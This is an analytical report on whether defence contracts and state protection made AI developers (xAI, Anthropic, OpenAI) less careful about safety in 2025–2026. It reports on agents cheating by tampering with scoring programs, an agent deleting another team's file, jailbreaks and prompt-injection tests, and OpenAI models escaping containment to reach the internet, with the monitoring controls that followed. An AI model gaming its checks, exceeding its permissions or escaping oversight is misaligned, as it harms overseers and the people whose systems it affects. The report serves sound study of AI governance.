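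| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C− | D | F |
| Information sharing | C+ | C | D |

Risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, is the area closest to the kind of care that moral hazard should reduce. It is also the only area in which xAI's grade was higher in 2026 than before the contract, though reviewers still found "gaping holes" in its testing. The largest declines since December were in governance and information sharing. The missing survey probably contributed to both, since nearly half of its questions concern whistleblower policies, which count towards governance, and refusing to answer makes a company less open. The refusal doesn't show that xAI's testing got worse.

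The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Of the four, only Meta had no defence contract.

### The missing control group

Meta was the only leading US developer without a contract, and it is a doubtful comparison because it had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024. If working with the military leads developers to hope for protection, Meta may already have had some of that hope.

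Mistral has no contract of this kind with the Pentagon, but it presents itself as a champion of European sovereignty and seeks defence work in Europe, so it may expect help from European governments. It entered the index only in 2026, so it has no earlier score for comparison, but its last place shows that a developer can have a poor safety record without a Pentagon contract. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek deal with the Chinese government, whose rules and favours are quite different from Washington's.

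The Defense Department also did not choose its suppliers at random. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described them as leading frontier companies. Those companies would have competed most fiercely with one another even without military work, which could have made them less careful regardless of the contracts. They also had the most public attention and the most safety staff, which could have raised their scores and hidden any harm the contracts did.

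Other policies changed at about the same time. Nine days after the announcement, the White House published a plan to speed up AI development. The plan favoured American developers whether or not they had contracts. In August 2025 the EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose AI began to apply, which gave many of the same companies a reason to document their safety work better. A comparison of scores from July 2025 and July 2026 cannot separate the effects of these policies from those of the contracts.

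### xAI and Musk's relations with the government

xAI's political connections make it the strongest candidate for moral hazard among the four. Musk endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024 and spent more than $250 million to help elect him and other Republicans. He then led the administration's effort to cut government spending until the end of May 2025. On 5 June the two men fell out in public, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. By November 2025 Musk was again a guest at the White House.

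Fisman and Wang used similar changes when they compared Chinese companies with and without former officials in charge. If political favour made xAI careless, its conduct should have been worse while Musk was in favour.

| Period | Musk and the government | xAI's safety record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | No alliance with Trump | Launched Grok as a chatbot that would answer questions others refused |
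| July 2024 to May 2025 | Close ally of Trump | Scored D− in the first index; missed the deadline for its complete framework |
| June and July 2025 | Public quarrel; defence contract | Released Grok 4 without a safety report |
| August 2025 | Quarrel unresolved | Published the report and a complete framework |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | Back in favour | Published another safety report; index score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 |
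| July and August 2026 | No clear break | Released Grok 4.5 without a safety report and Grok 4.6 with one |

xAI's conduct partly fits the political protection explanation. The company published its missing report and framework while Musk was out of favour, and its score fell after he returned to favour. But it released Grok 4 without a report about five weeks after Trump's threat, when it had more reason than before to fear punishment. xAI had probably planned the release before the quarrel, so the timing is only modest evidence against the explanation.

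The contract also came during the quarrel. Either the Defense Department wanted xAI's models for their own sake, or it had made its decision before June. Either way, the award is weak evidence that Musk's friendship with Trump brought xAI special treatment. A company protected by its owner's friendships would also be unwise to rely on that protection, since it could end suddenly.

Favour with the federal government gives a developer little protection from other governments. xAI's December 2025 framework states that the company complies with California's frontier AI law (xAI, 2025), and California can penalise it regardless of the president's opinion of Musk. If xAI had expected complete forbearance, it would have had little reason to rewrite its framework for California.

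xAI's safety reporting since then has been irregular but has not steadily declined. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, about a month after the company released Grok 4.5 without a safety report. Five days later xAI corrected several results in the card, including one on the MASK test of dishonesty. The corrections are a sign of care, although the original mistakes might have been due to haste.

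### Tests of the four contractors' models

Measuring the models themselves avoids some of the problems with grades for disclosure. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times, and averaged the share of runs in which they cheated.

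| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best and worst results both come from companies that received the same contracts in 2025, though Anthropic has since lost its contract in a dispute over how the military could use its models. The four open-weight models in the test fell in between, at 16.6% to 44.1%. The contracts therefore explain the differences poorly. So does political alignment, because a model from Google cheated more often than Grok, and Google's two models in the table differ by 55 points.

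The figures are imprecise. If an agent either always or never cheats in a given scenario, a rate near 50% from 25 scenarios has a margin of error of about 20 points. Chance could explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok 4.7, but not why both did so much worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

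A high rate of cheating does not by itself prove carelessness, because developers may train against cheating with equal effort but different success, or may concentrate on different dangers. When Gray Swan tested whether attackers could hijack agents with instructions hidden in ordinary content, the attacks succeeded least often against two Gemini 4 models, at 2.3% and 2.5%, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. An observer could therefore call Google the most or the least careful company in the tracker, depending on which test they chose.

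Safeguards that stop models from helping with weapons bear more directly on catastrophic risk. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make one model from each of the four contractors reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the researchers found no general way around their safeguards for less than an estimated $14,000. They broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was several months older than the other models, which may partly explain its result, but Grok 4.5 had been released in July.

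Weak safeguards at xAI and Google would be consistent with moral hazard if the two companies expected more protection than OpenAI and Anthropic did, but Google has little need for a rescue.

### Late entry and the owner's views

xAI had a low safety grade before it won the contract. The first index, in December 2024, gave it a D−, compared with an F for Meta, a D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a C for Anthropic, according to the United Nations University. By then Musk was already Trump's ally, so this grade cannot show whether xAI was careful before the alliance. Less evidence survives from that earlier period, because xAI was founded only in 2023.

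xAI's late start is a plausible reason for its missing tests and reports. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 when xAI began, so xAI was in a hurry to catch up. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained Grok on their outputs, according to *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models* in the newsletter Awesome Agents Weekly. Copying a rival's abilities this way could improve a company's models faster than its safety team can grow.

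But late entry does not make neglect inevitable. Anthropic was founded six years after OpenAI and has the highest score in the index. A late start also does not fully explain xAI's record, because its score fell in 2026 even as it hired staff and gained experience. Reviewers that year saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Musk's views explain a different part of the record, xAI's handling of offensive content. He has long objected to chatbots that refuse controversial requests, and xAI advertised Grok's willingness to answer them eight months before he endorsed Trump. This preference could easily lead to weak limits on such content. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs.

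Musk's views are a worse explanation for neglecting catastrophic risks. He helped found OpenAI partly out of fear of such risks, signed the institute's 2023 call for a pause in AI development and supported a strict Californian safety bill in August 2024, after endorsing Trump. Someone with those opinions should want thorough tests for biological weapons risks, so competition or poor organisation is a more likely reason for the gaps in xAI's testing.

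The fall in xAI's score in 2026 remains the best evidence for political protection, because it followed Musk's return to favour, and neither his long-held views nor xAI's late start changed then. But in February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The merger could have disrupted xAI's safety work and its dealings with outsiders. It also made xAI part of a company the US government depends on to launch astronauts and military satellites. If xAI came to expect more protection that year, SpaceX's importance to the government may have been a better reason than Musk's friendship with Trump.

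## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its revised safety policy

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic lost its place as a military supplier and OpenAI won a classified agreement. If state protection makes developers less careful, Anthropic should have become more careful and OpenAI less so. Instead, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise that week. This is only weak evidence against moral hazard, because Anthropic had been working on the change for about a year and kept its existing safeguards. OpenAI's safety practice did not clearly decline in the months after its agreement.

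### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first major AI company to agree to work on classified US military networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its contracts had never covered the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Under such terms, Anthropic could no longer forbid legal uses.

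The department wanted the same terms from OpenAI, Google and xAI. An official claimed in mid-February that one of the three had already accepted them (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). OpenAI and xAI reached agreements for classified work before the end of the month.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If he refused, Anthropic could lose its contract of up to $200 million and be put on what was effectively a government blacklist, according to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). Amodei refused on 26 February. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* quotes him as saying that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons.

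| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth issues his ultimatum; Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its safety framework |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; OpenAI reaches its classified agreement |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 27 August | A judge in San Francisco strikes down one designation |
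| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Besides cancelling a contract, the government barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No other AI company, even in China, had faced equivalent sanctions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

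Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the federal ban and the order to contractors. Her ruling left the Defense Department free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

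The appeals court in Washington sided with Hegseth by two votes to one. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

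### What version 3.0 changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched each level of dangerous ability with required safeguards. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes that commitment.

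| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever Anthropic could not keep risk acceptable | Required only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Threshold for automating AI research | A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, with stricter rules for a more capable one | Only the higher threshold remains: a model that could fit two years of past AI progress into one |
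| Safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Risk Reports | None | One every three to six months |
| Safety Roadmap | None | A public list of goals, which are not binding |

Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing security protections, but it no longer promises to reach the level needed to stop the most capable state-backed thieves. This matters because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Zhu classified 56 of the revision's 60 changes to existing commitments as weakening them.

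Anthropic would still delay a very capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one like it. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument and Anthropic could not. Neither rule applies if even one close rival is careless, which is when developers feel the most pressure to hurry.

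The Risk Reports cover every model Anthropic has released and any internal model that adds significant risk. Anthropic must explain in them why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a very capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from it that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic (2026) later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request such a review.

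### The earlier escape clause

Anthropic's promise to pause had always been conditional. The 2023 version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

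Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old safety policy started from strong safeguards that the company might lower because of its rivals, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that it might raise. The difference matters most when Anthropic does not know how careful a rival is, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the strong safeguards and is now a reason not to adopt them.

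Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise that the company would break. They also value the Risk Reports, though these rely mostly on Anthropic's own account. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

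A promise can influence a company's behavior even if the company would break it under severe pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, credits the old version with making Anthropic's staff work harder to stop users getting around its safeguards (Karnofsky, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If staff believed this, removing the promise could make them feel less urgency. Karnofsky hopes the fear of publicly missing a Roadmap goal will motivate them instead.

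### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its danger thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and it could not meet some of the higher requirements without help from others. The thresholds were hard to apply in biology, for example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either.

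Competition is central to Anthropic's argument. The company wrote that if it paused while its rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had spoken of "commercial pressure" shortly before the revision and suggested that strict safety measures had made it harder for Anthropic to compete. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that concern for safety had motivated the change. The Center for AI Safety sees the revision as part of a trend in which AI companies weaken their promises as the potential profits grow.

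Anthropic's account does not separate competition from government policy, because weak regulation makes competition more dangerous. In the earlier testing example, a developer that loses $25 million for each week of delay tests for 13.9 weeks. If a law forced its rivals to test for longer too, and so halved the cost of delay to $12.5 million, the developer would test for 10 × ln 8, or 20.8, weeks, which is about seven weeks longer. An observer could attribute the difference to either the rivals or the government's choice not to regulate, although the developer expects no rescue in either case.

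The old policy was also about to become more demanding. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling out this ability was becoming "increasingly difficult". Under the old policy, a model that crossed this threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and turned the requirement into a recommendation for the industry. However, Anthropic had already voluntarily published a report on this risk for Opus 4.6.

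The higher thresholds would have constrained Anthropic far more. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and that the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. His account deserves weight because he is an insider and it does not flatter the company. It also suggests that Anthropic may have revised the policy because a promise that had been easy to keep was about to become harder, whether or not the company hoped for a rescue.

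### Whether losing protection made Anthropic more careful

The publication date makes the case against moral hazard look stronger than it is. Anthropic published version 3.0 three days before Trump's order, on the day Hegseth made his threat. Karnofsky had started pushing for the change in February 2025, and nobody could have rewritten the policy in response to a threat made that day. Anthropic could have postponed the announcement, but it did not yet know whether Hegseth would carry out the threat.

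If the decision date matters more than the publication date, the case could even be evidence of moral hazard. Anthropic already had its agreement for classified work when Karnofsky began, and it won its Pentagon contract five months later. It therefore developed the weaker policy while its standing with the military was improving. However, Karnofsky describes problems with the old policy that would have existed without any military customers. Outsiders also don't know when Anthropic's leaders agreed on the final text.

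Anthropic's conduct after the blacklisting is a better test. By the end of May, it had made three small revisions to its policy. The first clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. The second gave the Trust its new powers over outside reviews, which is a modest improvement. The third changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger Anthropic was worried about. By 2 April, Anthropic had also met two goals in its Roadmap, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. All this is consistent with Anthropic taking slightly more care, but it had set the Roadmap goals before it lost the government's business.

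More importantly, the promise it dropped concerned future models, and Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

Losing the government's business could also have made Anthropic less careful. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, which reduces its franchise value. Suppose that before the dispute a disaster would have cost the company $50 billion and it expected the state to absorb 5% of that, leaving $47.5 billion of its own at stake. If it then lost all state protection and $3 billion of business, it would have $47 billion at stake. In the testing model, it would test for about 0.1 weeks less (10 × ln(47.5/47)). The loss of business would slightly outweigh the loss of protection, much as the Landesbanken took more risk once they had less profit to protect.

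As these invented figures illustrate, the simple prediction that Anthropic would take more care holds only if the protection was worth more to it than the business it lost. Otherwise, even a company that had been relying on the state might not have changed its testing.

### Whether Anthropic expected to remain indispensable

Anthropic may have believed that it was still protected. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, who once led a Pentagon project on AI for drone footage, as saying that Claude was already widely used across the government, including in classified settings. A company in that position could reasonably expect the government to back down, or to return after a short dispute.

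Later events partly support this view. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 2 September. On 11 September the department was still moving its classified work to other models and hoped to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Judge Lin also noted that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work with Anthropic after the designation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

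But the state would not necessarily rescue a supplier just because it takes more than six months to replace. The department accepted the disruption and found other suppliers. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the military's need for AI during a conflict against the harm to Anthropic, which it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Military demand for the technology therefore did not protect Anthropic.

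If Anthropic did expect to remain indispensable, it expected no less protection in February than before. Moral hazard would then give no reason to predict more care, so the episode would not be evidence against it. Internal forecasts of government revenue from that month would help to show what Anthropic expected, since a company that expected to win the dispute would have kept most of that revenue in its plans.

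### Pressure to please the government

A developer might also weaken its safety promises because it fears the government. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the new policy to the Pentagon's pressure on the company. Anthropic had been trying to improve its relations with the administration. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it had recently added a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump to its board and had explored taking investment from a fund led by Donald Trump Jr.

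This explanation does not account well for why Anthropic dropped its pause promise. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept both limits despite serious consequences, and the promise it dropped was not mentioned in his ultimatum. A source also told Duffy and Eadicicco of CNN that the policy change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. That claim is not conclusive on its own, but Anthropic's refusal of Hegseth's demands two days later makes it more believable. Anthropic may still have hoped that a less demanding policy would improve its general reputation in Washington.

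The dispute could have more influence on other suppliers. The government punished Anthropic for its refusal on autonomous weapons, which a source close to the company described as a judgement about product safety. A rival could conclude that a safeguard which might block a military user is bad for business, and loosen it for fear of similar punishment, without expecting the state to pay for any resulting harm. To an outsider, this could look the same as moral hazard.

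Fear of the Pentagon and hope of a rescue after a catastrophe should affect different safeguards. A company that fears the Pentagon has reason to weaken limits that get in the way of military users, but much less reason to skip tests of whether ordinary customers could use a model to make a biological weapon. Hope of a rescue would give a company reason to neglect those tests too.

### OpenAI after its classified agreement

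The terms of OpenAI's classified agreement with the Pentagon, like its earlier decision to allow military uses, are poor evidence of how carefully it tests its models. Axios reported that by mid-February OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift, for their Pentagon work, the limits that apply to ordinary users. That is a real change in safeguards, but it applies to only one customer and came before OpenAI's classified agreement.

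The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's score fell by 0.01 points and OpenAI's by 0.03. Anthropic therefore gained 0.02 points relative to OpenAI, the direction expected under moral hazard. But a single expert changing one grade by one letter in one of the six areas would have moved the overall score by more than 0.02 points. The experts also knew about version 3.0 when they graded Anthropic, so the weaker promise could have lowered its grades and hidden an improvement in its practice.

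xAI, which also gained a classified agreement, lost 0.52 points. That fits the prediction much better, but the merger with SpaceX and the unreturned survey could also explain the fall.

OpenAI's testing record is no clearer. SecureBio had only eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April, but METR had received even less time with some models long before the agreement, and OpenAI gave METR deeper access in June. The disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex came three weeks before the agreement, so the agreement could have caused it only if OpenAI was already counting on the deal. The Hugging Face break-in in July could mean that OpenAI had become less careful since February, or that more capable models had got past unchanged precautions.

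OpenAI may also have gained less protection than the agreement suggests. On the day it became a classified supplier, the government cut off another supplier over contract terms. OpenAI's executives might reasonably have concluded that the Pentagon's favour was valuable but easy to lose, and that it depended more on obedience than on safety. The classified work is the largest gap in the evidence. If OpenAI relaxed its testing only for the versions it supplied to the military, secrecy could keep the change out of system cards, index scores and evaluators' public reports.

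## Government restraint and company pauses in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. If developers had been careless because they expected the government to be lenient, these actions should have made them more careful. OpenAI paused training twice over the next few months, and both companies strengthened their safeguards. But OpenAI's models had broken out of the systems meant to contain them, which explains the pauses better than fear of the government does.

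### The June interventions

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

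Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws.

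The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman called the change "bad news" when he announced it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch.

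The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find it hard to refuse a request.

### Why June is a weak test of moral hazard

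The limited release of GPT-5.6 shows the government's caution more than OpenAI's. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI's original plan for a general release is better evidence of its judgement, though that plan may have been safe.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the new safeguard may have satisfied officials without making anyone much safer. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new ways to bypass its safeguards.

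Anthropic took some precautions before the government intervened. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards against hacking. In April it also decided against a wide release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have forced that choice.

Even a clear increase in care after June would not prove that developers had been relying on the state. A new penalty gives every developer a reason to be careful, whether or not it expected protection before. Suppose developers learned in June that a disaster would bring restrictions costing them another $5 billion. In the testing model from earlier, the effects would be:

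| | Own loss before | Own loss after | Weeks of testing before | Weeks of testing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that expects no state protection | $50 billion | $55 billion | 13.9 | 14.8 |
| Developer that expects the state to absorb half the original loss | $25 billion | $30 billion | 6.9 | 8.8 |

The protected developer adds about twice as much testing as the other, because the penalty is larger relative to what it already had at stake. To use this difference to look for moral hazard, an outsider would need to know how much each developer expected to lose, not just that both tested for longer.

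If developers thought the withdrawal was political, they had more reason to befriend officials than to improve their tests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" and says it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

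They also had reason to doubt that the government could do it again. An essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that export-control law was a poor fit for the order. In 2025, the Commerce Department had rescinded a rule that would have listed model weights as a controlled item.

At the same time, the government was becoming a more eager customer. On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. By the end of June, a developer could therefore have expected more supervision before a release and more help after a failure.

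Official approval could create moral hazard, because a developer might expect the officials who cleared a model to share the blame if it caused harm. The administration approved the broad release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the same month that the model was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in happened during OpenAI's internal tests, which the approval did not cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later refused AI companies a liability shield, which would have discouraged any hope at OpenAI that approval would protect it.

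A control group would be hard to find because the government's actions affected most developers. According to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026), it was unclear for two weeks whether officials had singled out Anthropic or were starting an industry-wide policy. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 pointed to the latter, which gave all the leading American developers reason to expect similar treatment.

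Government restraint did not make every developer visibly more careful. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 9 July without a safety report, less than a month after the government had taken Anthropic's models off the market. xAI may have assumed that officials cared only about hacking, or that they would be more lenient with it than with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's pauses and new controls

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI said it paused because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

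A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. The August pause delayed OpenAI's research but did not keep its most dangerous model off the market for long.

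The second pause began on 20 September, after OpenAI's monitoring detected a research model gaining limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (凤凰网, 2026). During this pause, OpenAI also delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

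OpenAI described its new controls in November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*:

- Frontier models train without a live connection to the internet.
- OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of their test environments so that staff can find the weaknesses first.
- A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If Control Room itself fails during frontier research, output also stops.
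- Staff must complete a review before a model moves from research to use inside the company, and another before its release.

The controls are also faster than those OpenAI announced in August. Under those rules, the system was meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A model could therefore keep running for an hour after a problem was detected. Now a run pauses automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has escaped onto the internet. The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system gives the order, so an undetected breach can still last much longer. OpenAI admits that it cannot guarantee that stronger models will stay contained.

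These measures are better evidence of care than a rewritten safety framework, because they take up OpenAI's research time and computing power. Some of OpenAI's other plans are less firm. In September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it also called full safety cases (detailed arguments that a system is safe) an "aspirational north star".

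The new controls mostly protect against accidents during training and testing, whereas the government had restricted models at release. A developer that feared only another forced withdrawal would have spent its money on safeguards for released models. Government restraint is therefore a poor explanation for the pauses, though still a possible one. The June order also directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and Pringle reports that Trump claimed in September that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies.

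### Other explanations for the pauses

| Possible cause | When it arose | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government restraint | June | Possible, though aimed at releases | Possible, though aimed at releases |
| Containment failures | July and September | One of OpenAI's stated reasons | OpenAI's stated reason |
| OpenAI's promise about Critical models | April 2025 | Fits well | Fits partly |
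| Public alarm and resignations | Mostly September | Mostly too late | Possible |
| Leaders' call for a slowdown | September | Too late | Possible |
| Shortage of computing power | Reported in September | No clear evidence | Possible |

The containment failures fit the timing of the pauses best. The second pause began on the day of the second failure, while more than two months separated the withdrawal of Anthropic's models from OpenAI's first announcement. In the testing model, a developer could respond to such a failure by raising its estimate of the chance that an untested AI model causes a disaster. If that estimate rose from 2% to 4%, the developer would test for 6.9 weeks longer. It would add exactly as much testing if it stopped expecting the state to absorb half its loss, so the length of a pause cannot show which of the two changes caused it.

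In April 2025, more than a year before the June interventions, OpenAI had also promised to put safeguards in place during the development of any model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, and announced the pause 11 days later. It was keeping an expensive promise while many developers were weakening theirs, which counts against the idea that it no longer cared about a disaster.

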